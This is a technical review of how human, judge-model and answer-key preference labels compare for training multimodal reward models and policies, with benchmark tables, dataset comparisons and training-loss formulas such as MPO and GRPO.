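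Some labels don't reflect a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever cues are at hand. Checking whether a person answers consistently helps identify these labels, because a real preference should be fairly stable. In two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Purely random answers would rarely shift the results so far in one direction, so the inconsistent annotators were also biased.

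Another way to separate taste from error is to state the preference as a written criterion and ask people to apply it, as Omni-RewardBench does. The criterion can change which response wins. Jin and colleagues first recorded which response a model preferred without a criterion. On pairs where the criterion favoured the other response, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was about 26% lower than on the rest, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was about 18% lower.

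In *A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models* (Gao, Hadfield-Menell and Ma, 2026), each prompt has a photograph, a stated preference, a question and four possible actions. People may disagree about whether to arrange books by colour or by title, but they should be able to agree on what suits someone who wants them arranged by colour. Five participants answered each prompt and could choose "other" if there was no single right answer.

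A majority of raters chose the same answer for 76 of 84 prompts, and for 36 of 44 in a version that refers to objects by lettered boxes in the image. The researchers discarded the other prompts, and GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, matched the majority on 94.7% and 88.9% of those that remained. Counting all the prompts, it matched a majority on 86% and 73%. GPT-5-mini had also written the questions, which probably made them easier for it to answer. The result shows that a model can apply a stated preference, but not that it can guess an unstated one or choose between people who want different things.

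### What people add to an answer key

An answer key can't be used to rank two responses if both give the correct final answer or both get it wrong. Multimodal RewardBench has 654 such pairs, and people labeled all of them.

Raters can also penalise an answer for what it leaves out. Yasunaga and colleagues told their annotators to treat major omissions as errors, so "this is a photo of a person" fails as a detailed caption even though it is true and would pass a check for false statements.

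Some requests cannot have an answer key. One prompt in Omni-RewardBench asks for a poem about the two cats in a photograph, and the criterion is how vividly the first stanza sets the scene. An answer key can't capture tone or usefulness either, and people weigh them differently in different settings. When Broukhim and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices, listeners more often wrote about the "user" and "help", while readers more often mentioned "detail".

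A correct answer does not guarantee safety either. Under the *MM-RLHF* guidelines, raters check whether a response about a sensitive subject, such as a medical image, gives suitable warnings, whether it reveals private information, and whether it treats people fairly. A response could identify a disease correctly and still do badly on these criteria.

A judge model can consider all these qualities too. People have a clear advantage over an answer key here, but whether they have one over a judge model depends on how well the model interprets the image and how closely its standards match theirs.

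### Where people go wrong

Human raters miss visual details, especially in long responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues say that even skilled annotators find it hard to spot small differences between long or specialised answers. They report an average of six minutes per long question in one passage and more than eight in another. At those rates, a single pass through the 9,575 long image questions would take about 960 to 1,280 hours.

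Presentation also influences raters. In the speech study, participants gave higher ratings to longer replies and to whichever reply they heard or read second. The effect of length was about 40% stronger for text, perhaps because a reader can see at a glance which reply is longer. Some longer replies may have deserved their higher ratings, but the order of two replies is unrelated to their quality. Researchers can vary the order so that its effect cancels out across raters, although this makes individual raters disagree more.

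Participants in a text study, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), showed a similar liking for style. They rated human and AI annotations of offensive language as about equally accurate, but 43.9% preferred the AI annotator overall and 23.4% preferred the human, apparently because the AI's annotations were better organised.

Showing raters a model's suggested ranking can change the labels they give. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of suggestions with 410 people who were tagging quotes from community discussions by theme. Those who saw a model's suggested tags were not faster. In the main experiment they took at least 66 seconds per quote, compared with 54 without suggestions, though they also had to rate the suggestions. They felt more confident and accepted the tags often enough to change the overall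 distribution of labels. When the researchers used those labels as the correct answers, the model's measured accuracy went up. The same could happen with preference labels, and a judge would then look more accurate because people had seen its choices first.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked AI-completed tables of emissions data showed only a weak tendency to leave the AI's errors uncorrected. Those who liked AI less were more accurate.

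Reliability also costs money. At the $12 an hour that Broukhim and colleagues paid, one person's comparison of two replies costs about 26 cents for text and 45 cents for audio. With nine raters, each comparison costs about $2.40 for text and $4.10 for audio. At $250 an hour, three experts who each spend six minutes on a pair cost $75. GPT-4V's ratings for VLFeedback cost about 0.4 cents per set of four responses.

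### A verdict, a correction or a sentence?

Human raters can score and edit responses as well as choose between them. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) reports that the developers of Meta's Llama 3.1 collected ratings on a seven-point scale and let annotators edit the chosen response. This feedback contains more information than a choice alone but takes longer to give.

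Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, measured this trade-off. They asked 149 people to check descriptions of short video clips and kept the results of 136. Half the descriptions contained errors. Each person used one form of feedback for up to 100 clips in 30 minutes. The researchers then trained two video models to judge whether a description was accurate, using each form of feedback in turn. The table shows the models' accuracy.

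| Feedback | What the person does | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | Says whether the description is correct | 80% | 65% |
| Error selection | Marks the wrong words | 80% | 57% |
| Error correction | Replaces the wrong words | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | Rewrites the description or adds to it | 90% | 75% |

Free-text feedback gave the best results, but yes-or-no answers came close for one model and were by far the quickest to give. Marking which words were wrong took longer than answering yes or no and did not improve accuracy. These results are tentative because the test used only ten clips. The prompts also included the person's feedback, so a model could do well by relying on it without analyzing the video closely.

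The findings about the people rest on much more data. Free text gave the most complete and accurate feedback for the first three-quarters of the session. In the last quarter, its quality fell below that of marking or correcting words, and people wrote their answers faster, which suggests that they were tired or bored. Broukhim and colleagues found no such decline over 20 comparisons, even though listening to them took about 45 minutes. This may be because people made only 20 judgements instead of 100, and moving a slider probably takes less effort than writing a sentence.

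Shahriari and colleagues also tested whether a language model could turn quick feedback into full sentences. This raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82% when people had corrected the words, but lowered it from 65% to 26% when they had only answered yes or no. Someone who changes "bags of books" to "paper towels" has supplied the missing fact, so the language model only has to phrase it, whereas after a plain "no" it has to guess what was wrong. Zhang, Yu and colleagues faced the same risk when they had GPT-4o expand their annotators' brief comments into critiques for training a reward model, and they instructed GPT-4o to add nothing speculative.

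## Which labels train the better reward model?

To compare labels alone, researchers would have people and an automatic method label the same response pairs, then train the same reward model on each set of labels. A literature search found no multimodal study with this design. The available experiments compare whole datasets, which differ in size, questions, images and responses as well as in labels. Using the same number of pairs from each dataset removes only the difference in size.

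### Four public datasets at equal size

In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on each of four public datasets and on random samples of the same size from their own pairs. GPT-5.2 had labelled those pairs with access to the reference answer. The table shows overall accuracy on three reward benchmarks.

| Public dataset | Source of its labels | Pairs | Trained on the public pairs | Trained on the researchers' own pairs |
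|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | Human raters | 50,000 | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| RLAIF-V | Models checking one claim at a time | 83,000 | 73.2% | 78.5% |
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V, without a reference answer | 317,000 | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| MMPR v1.2 | Mostly a check against the reference answer | 337,000 | 65.9% | 78.7% |

Training on the researchers' own pairs gave the better reward model in every row, by 5 to 13 points. Besides their labels, those pairs had the advantage of responses from newer models, including a version of GPT-5. The judge, GPT-5.2, is also about two years newer than the one used for VLFeedback. The first row therefore shows that a recent judge with reference answers can produce a better training set than an existing human-labelled one, but not that the judge would label the same pairs better than people would.

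The datasets in the table differ in size, but increasing the researchers' own dataset from 50,000 pairs to 337,000 raised accuracy by only 1.2 points. If size matters as little for the public datasets, their scores are roughly comparable, and human labels are slightly less effective than the two sets of judge labels and much more effective than the correctness labels.

Even that small gap depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Overall accuracy pools 6,128 test pairs, 4,711 of them from Multimodal RewardBench. If each benchmark counts equally, the human-labelled set scores 73.9%, RLAIF-V 74.1% and VLFeedback 73.4%, which is close to a tie. MMPR is still last, at 69.6%.

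### When training and test labels share a standard

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks.

| Training pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF, 50,000 | 51.2% | 75.7% | 94.7% |
| Researchers' own, 50,000 | 75.9% | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| RLAIF-V, 83,000 | 77.9% | 71.9% | 72.4% |
| VLFeedback, 317,000 | 63.4% | 74.9% | 81.8% |
| MMPR v1.2, 337,000 | 70.9% | 64.4% | 73.5% |
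| Researchers' own, 337,000 | 77.7% | 78.8% | 81.2% |

The model trained on MM-RLHF did little better than guessing on VL-RewardBench, but it got 161 of the 170 pairs right on the MM-RLHF project's benchmark. The model trained on the researchers' own pairs got 131. The MM-RLHF model may have scored higher because it learned what the project's annotators value, or because it learned to recognise which response came from the better model. A benchmark from the same project can't distinguish between these explanations.

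About 5 of the 6.3 points by which MM-RLHF trails overall come from VL-RewardBench, which applies a different standard. Of its 1,247 pairs, 749 test hallucination and 317 test reasoning. For the reasoning pairs, GPT-4o drafted the labels and three of the paper's authors checked them against the reference answers (*VL-RewardBench*, 2024). A correct response beats an incorrect one, and if both are correct, the one with more complete and logical reasoning wins. The benchmark also pairs only responses whose word counts differ by less than 10%, so a reward model gains little by preferring long answers. MM-RLHF's annotators ranked responses on faithfulness, helpfulness and ethics together, and a model that learned their priorities could lose points here even if every label it trained on was sound.

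Yasunaga and colleagues used different standards for different categories of Multimodal RewardBench: human judgements for long answers to general prompts, expert checks of the reasoning for knowledge and mathematics, and existing answers for the rest. This mix may be why the reward model trained on the human-labelled set was only 2.3 points behind on this benchmark.

A benchmark score partly measures how closely the training labels resemble the test labels. A developer who wants a reward model to catch hallucinations has reason to train on labels that penalise them, whether people or an automated method produced those labels. The developer also needs test pairs from a different source to check whether the model has learned more than the labelling conventions of a single project.

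*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that 326 of the VL-RewardBench pairs overlap with RLAIF-V's training data. On those pairs, models fully trained on RLAIF-V scored 80%, compared with 60% to 64% for models that had never seen the data. On the other 921 pairs, they had no lead. The overlap could explain why RLAIF-V was the only public dataset to beat the DT2IT-MRM pairs on VL-RewardBench, unless Zhang and colleagues removed the shared examples before training on it.

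### Caption edits against judge labels

In October 2026, Li and colleagues compared 15,000 pairs of original and damaged captions with 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V. Neither set has human preference labels, so the experiment compares constructed labels with judge labels. They froze a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model and trained only the 2,048 weights that turn its internal state into a score. They also trained the whole language model on the RLAIF-V pairs. The Multimodal RewardBench column leaves out the short questions about images and the bias questions, where a preference for short or long answers can decide the score.

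| Training pairs | Part trained | Held-out pairs from the same set | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | VL-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench without the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with one word changed | 2,048 weights | 82.0% | 57.4% | 70.9% | 74.7% |
| Captions with mixed edits | 2,048 weights | 92% | 58.4% | 67.9% | – |
| RLAIF-V | 2,048 weights | 55.1% | 54.4% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
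| RLAIF-V | Language model | 63.7% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 72.7% |

With the model frozen, training on the caption edits gave scores 3 to 4 points higher on Multimodal RewardBench and 2 to 5 points higher on VL-RewardBench. For a 4-billion-parameter version, the gains were 3.5 and 6.2 points.

Training the language model on the same RLAIF-V pairs raised its accuracy on all of Multimodal RewardBench from 57.7% to 68.6%. On the five categories it gained 7 points and scored higher than the caption edits. Much of the earlier shortfall therefore came from freezing the model. The frozen model had only 2,048 weights to adjust and barely learned the RLAIF-V preferences, scoring 55.1% on held-out pairs from the same dataset. A changed colour or number was much easier to detect from its internal state.

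It is less clear whether caption edits would keep their lead if the whole model were trained on both sets. In an earlier series of runs with different settings, a model fully trained on mixed caption edits scored only 58.2% on Multimodal RewardBench. But in a plot of full training, caption edits score higher than RLAIF-V on a 674-pair sample of that benchmark over the first 250 steps.

Each result comes from a single training run. The comparison also controls for the number of pairs but not the amount of text. The captions averaged 204 tokens and the RLAIF-V responses 86, so the caption model was trained on more than twice as much text.

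### Judge labels with explanations

Kong and colleagues also compared two equal-size sets of judge labels. One was the image portion of their own dataset, in which two judges had agreed on a winner and explained the choice under five headings. The other came from LLaVA-Critic, a public dataset labeled by GPT-4o. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set and on an even mix of the two, first to imitate the labels and then with reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on the reasoning part of VL-RewardBench, averaged over three runs.

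| Training data | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues' pairs | 60.5% | 68.0% |
| LLaVA-Critic | 58.3% | 58.8% |
| Half of each | 58.2% | 62.0% |

After imitation, the models trained on the two datasets were only 2.2 points apart, or about 7 of the 317 test pairs. The gap grew to 9.2 points during reinforcement learning, which used a different reward for each dataset. The researchers rewarded the right verdict, a complete explanation and the correct format on their own data, but only a matching verdict or rating on LLaVA-Critic. The larger gap therefore reflects the training method as well as the labels.

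The sets were also less equal than their sizes suggest, because half of the LLaVA-Critic examples rate a single response, leaving that set with only half as many comparisons. The test used one split of one benchmark and provides no evidence about human labels, but its results suggest that a judge's explanation can be worth keeping when the training method can use it.

*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough comparison between critiques from people and from a model. The researchers rebuilt the MM-RLHF reward model, which writes a critique before giving a score, and replaced its human-based critiques with ones from GPT-4o. They say that the original did slightly better because people had written its critiques. The original did score higher on Multimodal RewardBench, with 67.1% against 60.4%, but on VL-RewardBench it averaged 51.0% across the three categories, against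 62.8% for the rebuilt version. The two versions also used different training pairs, so neither gap shows the effect of the critiques alone.

### What each dataset teaches

Zhang, Yang and colleagues also trained eleven reward models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each on a different dataset. The results are useful for showing which skills each dataset develops, but they can't be used to determine which labels are best because the datasets ranged from 22,000 to 2 million pairs.

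The table compares MMPR with a mixed dataset of 200,000 pairs, originally assembled for the reward model R1-Reward. The mix includes MM-RLHF and RLHF-V, which have human labels, and VLFeedback, which has judge labels.

| Test category | MMPR v1.2, 2 million pairs | Partly human mix, 200,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Multimodal RewardBench** | | |
| Correctness of general answers | 62.3% | 67.3% |
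| Preference between general answers | 49.8% | 62.4% |
| Knowledge | 59.2% | 68.4% |
| Mathematics | 75.1% | 79.0% |
| Coding | 41.8% | 57.2% |
| Safety and bias | 97.7% | 38.2% |
| Short questions about images | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| **VL-RewardBench** | | |
| Hallucination | 95.5% | 78.4% |
| Reasoning | 60.7% | 68.6% |
| General | 80.0% | 79.8% |

The reward model trained on MMPR scored higher overall on Multimodal RewardBench (69.8% against 67.9%), but only because of the safety and bias category, where favoring short answers can inflate the score. The model trained on the mix did better in every other category with a tenth as many training pairs, although its lead on short questions was negligible.

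The reward model trained on MMPR did no better than chance at predicting which response people preferred when they had judged both correct or both wrong. This is unsurprising, since most MMPR labels record only whether the final answer is right. RLAIF-V, whose labels reward accuracy, did equally badly at 49.2%. The mix reached 62.4%, and its human labels may have helped. But four text-only datasets scored between 57% and 66%, so a reward model can learn some of these preferences without human ratings of answers about images.

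More surprisingly, the mix was also ahead by 4 points in mathematics and 8 in reasoning, where correctness labels should be strongest. MMPR was strongest on hallucination, where RLAIF-V also did very well, at 92.4%.

Training on some datasets made reward models worse. Models trained on two multimodal sets, Omni-Align and MMIF, scored 30.4% and 37.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, far enough below 50% that they must have learned to favour some feature of the worse responses. A model trained on SHP, a set of 348,000 text pairs based on Reddit users' votes, scored 35.9% on VL-RewardBench, so a large number of human votes does not guarantee a useful reward model.

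These figures need some caution. The partly human mix scores 67.9% on Multimodal RewardBench in one of the paper's tables and 61.7% in another. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the final BaseReward model's published category scores on VL-RewardBench don't match its overall score. The category scores average 86.1% when weighted by the number of pairs, but the reported overall score is 82.2%. They could not reproduce the results because the model and some of its training data are not public.

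### Can text pairs stand in for image pairs?

Labelled text comparisons are far more plentiful than multimodal ones, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that text comparisons can be just as useful. They report an average across the multimodal benchmarks of 71.5% for a model trained on 63,000 text pairs and 64.0% for the one trained on MMPR. However, a plain average of the three accuracies they list is 68.9% for the text pairs and 70.9% for MMPR, which reverses the order. The two are close either way, which is a good result for a dataset without images.

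However, models trained on the four text datasets scored only 58% to 63% on the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench, more than 29 points below those trained on RLAIF-V or MMPR. Text comparisons can teach a model to prefer sound mathematics or a suitable refusal, but they give it no practice in checking a claim against a picture.

*MSRL* uses both kinds of data in sequence. The reward model first learns to compare responses from a large set of text preferences. It then trains on captions that stand in for images, and finally on the limited supply of pairs with real images. Reinforcement learning on text raised accuracy from 66.6% to 75.9% on VL-RewardBench and from 76.2% to 80.5% on Multimodal RewardBench. If that result holds more widely, developers could reserve expensive image labels for skills the model can't learn from text.

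### Cleaning public labels

Zhang and colleagues' reward model became less accurate when they added five public datasets with their original labels, but cleaning the datasets raised its accuracy above the starting level. They reversed the labels that a group of reward models voted against most strongly, kept the pairs whose labels matched their own reward model's preference, and had several multimodal models judge the rest.

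They worked in two rounds, cleaning the three automatically labelled datasets in the first and the two human-labelled ones, MM-RLHF and WildVision-Battle, in the second. In each round, they trained a new reward model on the enlarged dataset, used it to check all the data again, including their own pairs, and trained once more. Large models judge only the pairs that fail the reward model's check, so the method costs less than having them judge every pair.

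| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 470,000 | 79.1% | 79.3% | 84.7% | 79.4% |
| With all five sets, original labels | 942,000 | 77.9% | 74.2% | 92.9% | 75.5% |
| With three automatic sets, cleaned | 869,000 | 82.1% | 79.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| With two human sets as well, cleaned | 929,000 | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% | 80.5% |

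Almost all of the initial drop came from Multimodal RewardBench. With the three benchmarks weighted equally, the original labels raised average accuracy slightly, from 81.0% to 81.7%, because the model did much better on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. Whether the public data were harmful therefore depends on which benchmark is closest to the intended use.

Cleaning reversed the loss on Multimodal RewardBench but produced no gain there over the initial data. The improvement came mostly from VL-RewardBench. Adding the human-labelled sets in the second round raised the score on MM-RLHF-RewardBench by 7 points, or 12 pairs, but left it 6 pairs below the score with the original labels. Some of the labels that the models overruled may have reflected a real human preference. The procedure can't distinguish these from mistakes, because in both cases the models' choice differs from the person's.

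Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed some responses as well as filtering the labels. For *Skywork-VL Reward*, they combined LLaVA-Critic, RLAIF-V and a text dataset, then removed duplicates and pairs on which GPT-4o's judgement was unclear. They trained a temporary reward model on the remaining 200,000 pairs. If it gave the chosen response a low score, or scored the two responses almost equally, GPT-4o wrote a new chosen response. The new responses are probably better, but they also introduce the shortcut described earlier, because GPT-4o's style now appears mostly among the chosen responses. The researchers did not test whether their reward model had learned to recognise that style.

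### How developers mix their sources

Developers rarely choose a single kind of label. For Llama 3.1, released in 2024, Meta still relied on people to rate responses and sometimes to edit the better one. By 2025, developers were using different label sources for different tasks, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe several examples. Seed1.5-VL's reward model compares an answer with a reference answer. MiMo-VL, a multimodal model from Xiaomi, has one reward model for text questions and another for multimodal ones. GLM-4.1V-Thinking was trained with a different reward method for each type of data.

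For Skywork-VL Reward, human annotators handled the hardest material, making about 50,000 comparisons of reasoned answers in mathematics and science. They judged both the final answer and the reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues combined these comparisons with 150,000 public pairs, and the final dataset had about 190,000 pairs. They did not train a version without the human comparisons, so the effect of those comparisons is unknown.

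The benchmark scores are only weak evidence. The finished reward model scored 61.0% on VL-RewardBench's reasoning questions, while the model it started from scored 63.0% when asked to act as a judge. On hallucination, which the public data covered, the score rose from 42.0% to 80.0%. The annotators may have taught a kind of reasoning that the benchmark doesn't test, and RLAIF-V's overlap with the benchmark may have inflated the hallucination score. Still, these results provide no evidence that 50,000 human comparisons made the model better at judging reasoning.

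Jin and colleagues combined 248,000 existing pairs, including the 83,000 from RLAIF-V and 50,000 text comparisons, with 69,000 new pairs, each with a written criterion. The existing pairs train the reward model on general preferences, and the new ones train it to apply whatever standard the user states.

Mixing datasets can combine their strengths. For their final model, Zhang, Yang and colleagues kept seven of their eleven datasets, with 2.8 million pairs. A Qwen2.5-VL-7B reward model trained on all seven scored 79.9% on VL-RewardBench, 90.6% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench and 72.6% on Multimodal RewardBench. The best scores from any single dataset were 78.7%, 89.4% and 71.4%, and they came from different datasets. Mixing gained only 1.2 points on each benchmark, but it produced one model that did well on all three. The researchers had chosen the datasets using their scores on these same benchmarks,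 which probably inflates the result somewhat.

Human labels can also be useful outside the task they were collected for. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues added 133,000 pairs based on people's choices between generated images, and overall accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.4%. Accuracy also depended on how the choices were presented, which they tested by training on the same 50,000 choices in two formats. In the format that Jin and colleagues had used, the reward model sees one image at a time and scores the text prompt as if it were a response. A model trained this way reached 53.0%. When the model instead saw both images and scored the templated verdicts described earlier, it reached 63.1%. This difference was larger than most of those between datasets in the equal-size comparison.

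### The closest tests of the labeller

*Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes VP-Score, a reward model trained on an AI annotator's rankings of images. It has the same design as ImageReward, which was trained on human preferences. On three sets of human preferences, VP-Score's average accuracy was second only to HPS v2's among the reward models compared. A reward model trained on automatic labels can therefore predict human choices between images. However, the competing models were trained on different image pairs, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of using AI labels.

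For text, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) comes closer to a controlled experiment, although it compares ways of producing human labels. The same annotators labelled three similar subsets of data. For the first, they saw only the conversation and the two responses. For the second, they also received notes on the task, how subjective it was, and what a good answer should contain. For the third, they could also use search engines and advanced language models. Before the experiment, the researchers had trained reward models on each subset and found that the results differed by at most 0.6 points, so the data were about equally good.

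All three kinds of human label improved the starting reward model. The notes produced a gain of 1.1 points, and the full set of tools produced a gain of 3.2. The difference between unaided and well-equipped annotators can therefore be as large as some differences between human and automatic datasets. The annotators who produced the most useful labels had consulted language models before deciding, so those labels were not purely human.

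*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compares human and AI labels directly, again for text. Reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human preferences better than those trained on AI labels. The paper attributes this to the human training labels and the test labels coming from the same source, an advantage MM-RLHF also had on its own benchmark. But policies trained with the AI-label reward models performed comparably to those trained with the human-label ones on two tasks and better on a third.

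## Which labels train the better multimodal model?

Developers usually collect preference labels to improve the policy, the model that answers users. A better reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy, as the text-only comparison of human and AI labels showed. For multimodal models, the evidence differs by skill. Correctness labels have clearly improved reasoning. For hallucination, human corrections work better on some benchmarks and automatic pairs on others. For helpfulness and safety, researchers have mostly tested human labels and judge labels separately.

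### Reasoning and mixed preference optimization

Wang and colleagues built MMPR because many open multimodal models in 2024 did worse when they reasoned step by step. InternVL2-8B scored 58.3% on MathVista when it answered directly and 56.8% when it reasoned first. They attribute the drop to training by imitation, in which a model learns to predict each word of a good answer from the correct words before it. When the model answers a user, it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes, and these can build up more over a long chain of reasoning.

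Their training method, mixed preference optimization (MPO), adds up three losses, each with its own weight:

loss = w_p × preference loss + w_q × quality loss + w_g × generation loss.

The preference loss is the DPO loss, which compares the two responses. The quality loss treats each response separately. If r is the DPO reward of a response, β log(π/π_ref), and δ is a running average of recent rewards, then

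quality loss = −log σ(r_chosen − δ) − log σ(δ − r_rejected).

This loss falls as the chosen response's reward rises above the average and the rejected response's reward drops below it. The generation loss is the ordinary imitation loss, −log π(chosen) divided by the number of tokens. It rises whenever the policy becomes less likely to write the chosen response. The DPO loss alone does not prevent that drop in probability. If the typical token probability in the chosen response drops from 0.8 to 0.7, the generation loss rises from 0.22 to 0.36.

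Wang and colleagues compared MPO with plain imitation of the chosen responses.

| Training of InternVL2-8B | MathVista, direct answer | MathVista, with reasoning | M3CoT, direct answer | M3CoT, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.3% | 56.8% | 59.3% | 57.0% |
| Imitation of chosen responses | 62.7% | 64.2% | 63.9% | 67.8% |
| MPO | 64.5% | 67.0% | 77.2% | 79.2% |

The paper's headline gain on MathVista of 8.7 points, from 58.3% to 67.0%, compares direct answers before training with reasoned answers after it. With reasoning both times, the gain is 10.2 points. Most of that gain, 7.4 points, came from imitating responses with correct answers, and the other 2.8 came from adding the rejected responses and the other two losses. Imitating a random sample of the model's responses would have shown how much selecting correct ones contributed, but the paper does not report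 that test.

On M3CoT, MPO beat imitation by 11.4 points. MMPR includes training questions from M3CoT, so this gain is weaker evidence of better reasoning on unfamiliar questions. Scores also rose on two benchmarks outside MMPR's sources, from 20.4% to 25.7% on MathVision and from 33.6% to 39.8% on LogicVista. A 76-billion-parameter version improved from 67.5% to 70.9% on MathVista. These results date from 2024, and later InternVL models have replaced the ones tested.

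The choice of loss mattered too. Wang and colleagues tried ten preference-training algorithms on M3CoT questions, and almost all beat imitation. But models trained with DPO and its variants gained little or nothing from reasoning before answering until the researchers added the imitation loss. Two of the ten algorithms allow for some wrong labels, and neither did better than DPO with the imitation loss. Wrong labels were probably not the main obstacle here, since M3CoT's multiple-choice answers are easy to check.

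Training on correctness labels also improved the model's ability to follow instructions. Its score on IFEval, a text-only test of whether a model obeys requests about format, rose from 52.3% to 56.4%. Wang and colleagues credit the rule that labels responses without a clear final answer as rejected. They did not train a version on human comparisons of the same reasoning, so their results don't show whether human labels would have done better.

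### Using the reference answer as the reward

A reference answer can also guide training without any pairs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the policy answers a question several times, and a program compares each final answer with the reference. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), measures each reward against the other responses to the same question:

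advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose five of eight responses to the earlier question about bicycle sales are correct. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each correct response gets an advantage of +0.77 and each incorrect one gets −1.29. If only one response were correct, it would get +2.65 and the others would get −0.38 each. A rare success on a hard question therefore has a strong effect on training.

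DPO on MMPR uses responses that an earlier model wrote before training began. Reinforcement learning samples new responses as the policy changes, so it penalises wrong answers that the policy currently gives. It can also learn from all eight responses without pairing them, but it requires generating responses throughout training. Checker errors and lucky guesses remain weaknesses of correctness labels, and they now distort the reward directly. Prompts with no reference answer need another source of reward.

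Developers still train models on preference pairs. InternVL3's developers used them, and InternVL3.5's developers used fixed pairs first and then verifiable rewards. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open multimodal models, describes the reverse order. Its developers use reinforcement learning first, then DPO to improve truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following.

The prompts come from an existing preference dataset, whose responses and labels are discarded. The 8-billion-parameter model then trains by online DPO, writing new responses during training for a scorer or judge to label. The 70-billion-parameter model first trains on a fixed set of pairs. Neither stage uses images, so even the developers of a multimodal model may do this part of the training on text alone.

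The two projects suggest that training can be divided so that preference pairs either prepare a model for reinforcement learning or cover qualities that a reference answer can't capture. Two projects are too few to show how common either arrangement is.

### Hallucination: human corrections against automatic pairs

*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) compared human and automatic preference pairs by using DPO to train the same model, LLaVA 1.6-7B, separately on 5,000 random pairs from each of three datasets. MMHal-Bench contains open questions that are likely to make a model hallucinate, and POPE tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in an image. The recall column shows how many of the known objects in a photograph the model mentions in a full description.

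| Training pairs | Source of the labels | MMHal-Bench score | POPE | Object recall | LLaVA-Bench (open questions) | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.75 | 86.4% | 68.1% | 80.9 | 43.9 |
| RLHF-V | Human corrections | 3.35 | 84.4% | 64.7% | 72.1 | 39.7 |
| VLFeedback | Judge | 3.00 | 86.3% | 68.0% | 83.1 | 43.2 |
| POVID | Constructed | 2.93 | 88.2% | 71.8% | 81.9 | 43.4 |

The model trained on human corrections had the best score on MMHal-Bench and the worst in every other column. It also mentioned fewer of the objects in a photograph, so it may have avoided some hallucinations by saying less. POVID's pairs, which target invented details, helped most on the two measures that deal with objects.

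The 8.8-point drop on LLaVA-Bench may have little to do with human labelling. Many of the responses in RLHF-V came from Muffin, an older multimodal model, and annotators corrected their factual errors but did not make them as detailed as a stronger model's answers. VLFeedback's chosen responses often came from GPT-4V. A policy trained on either dataset learns some traits of the model that wrote the responses, as well as the preferences in the labels.

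The benchmarks also have faults. Amirloo and colleagues reviewed 100 answers marked wrong on POPE and found that as many as 20 of the benchmark's own answers were incorrect or disputable. The standard MMHal-Bench judge isn't given the image and sometimes penalises true details, so they gave their judge the image for the scores in the table.

Li and colleagues, who made VLFeedback, found a similar pattern with a different base model, Qwen-VL-Chat. They trained it on the 1,400 human corrections from the first version of RLHF-V and, separately, on 1,400 of their own pairs, each made from GPT-4V's highest- and lowest-rated responses to a prompt. The human corrections reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered scores on MM-Vet and on the part of MME that tests reasoning and knowledge. The GPT-4V-labelled pairs raised scores on MM-Vet and on the perception part of MME, while the MMHal-Bench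 score stayed about the same.

Comparing datasets at equal size is a demanding test for a cheap one. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of training data, using less than a fifth of VLFeedback had almost no effect, and 1,400 prompts is under 2% of it. Going from a fifth of the dataset to all of it raised the MM-Vet score from 45.1 to 49.9. GPT-4V's ratings for the whole dataset cost about $330, which would buy roughly 1,100 human comparisons at Sun and colleagues' rate.

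More data did not always help. In Amirloo and colleagues' experiments, going from 5,000 pairs to the full VLFeedback set raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 83.1 to 90.6 but lowered POPE accuracy from 86.3% to 81.8%. They got a better balance with a different set of 5,000 pairs, for which a GPT-4 model inserted errors into VLFeedback's top-ranked responses. Training on these pairs gave 88.6 on LLaVA-Bench and 87.5% on POPE. The preferred responses still came from the judge's rankings, but each rejected response differed from its partner mainly in the inserted errors.

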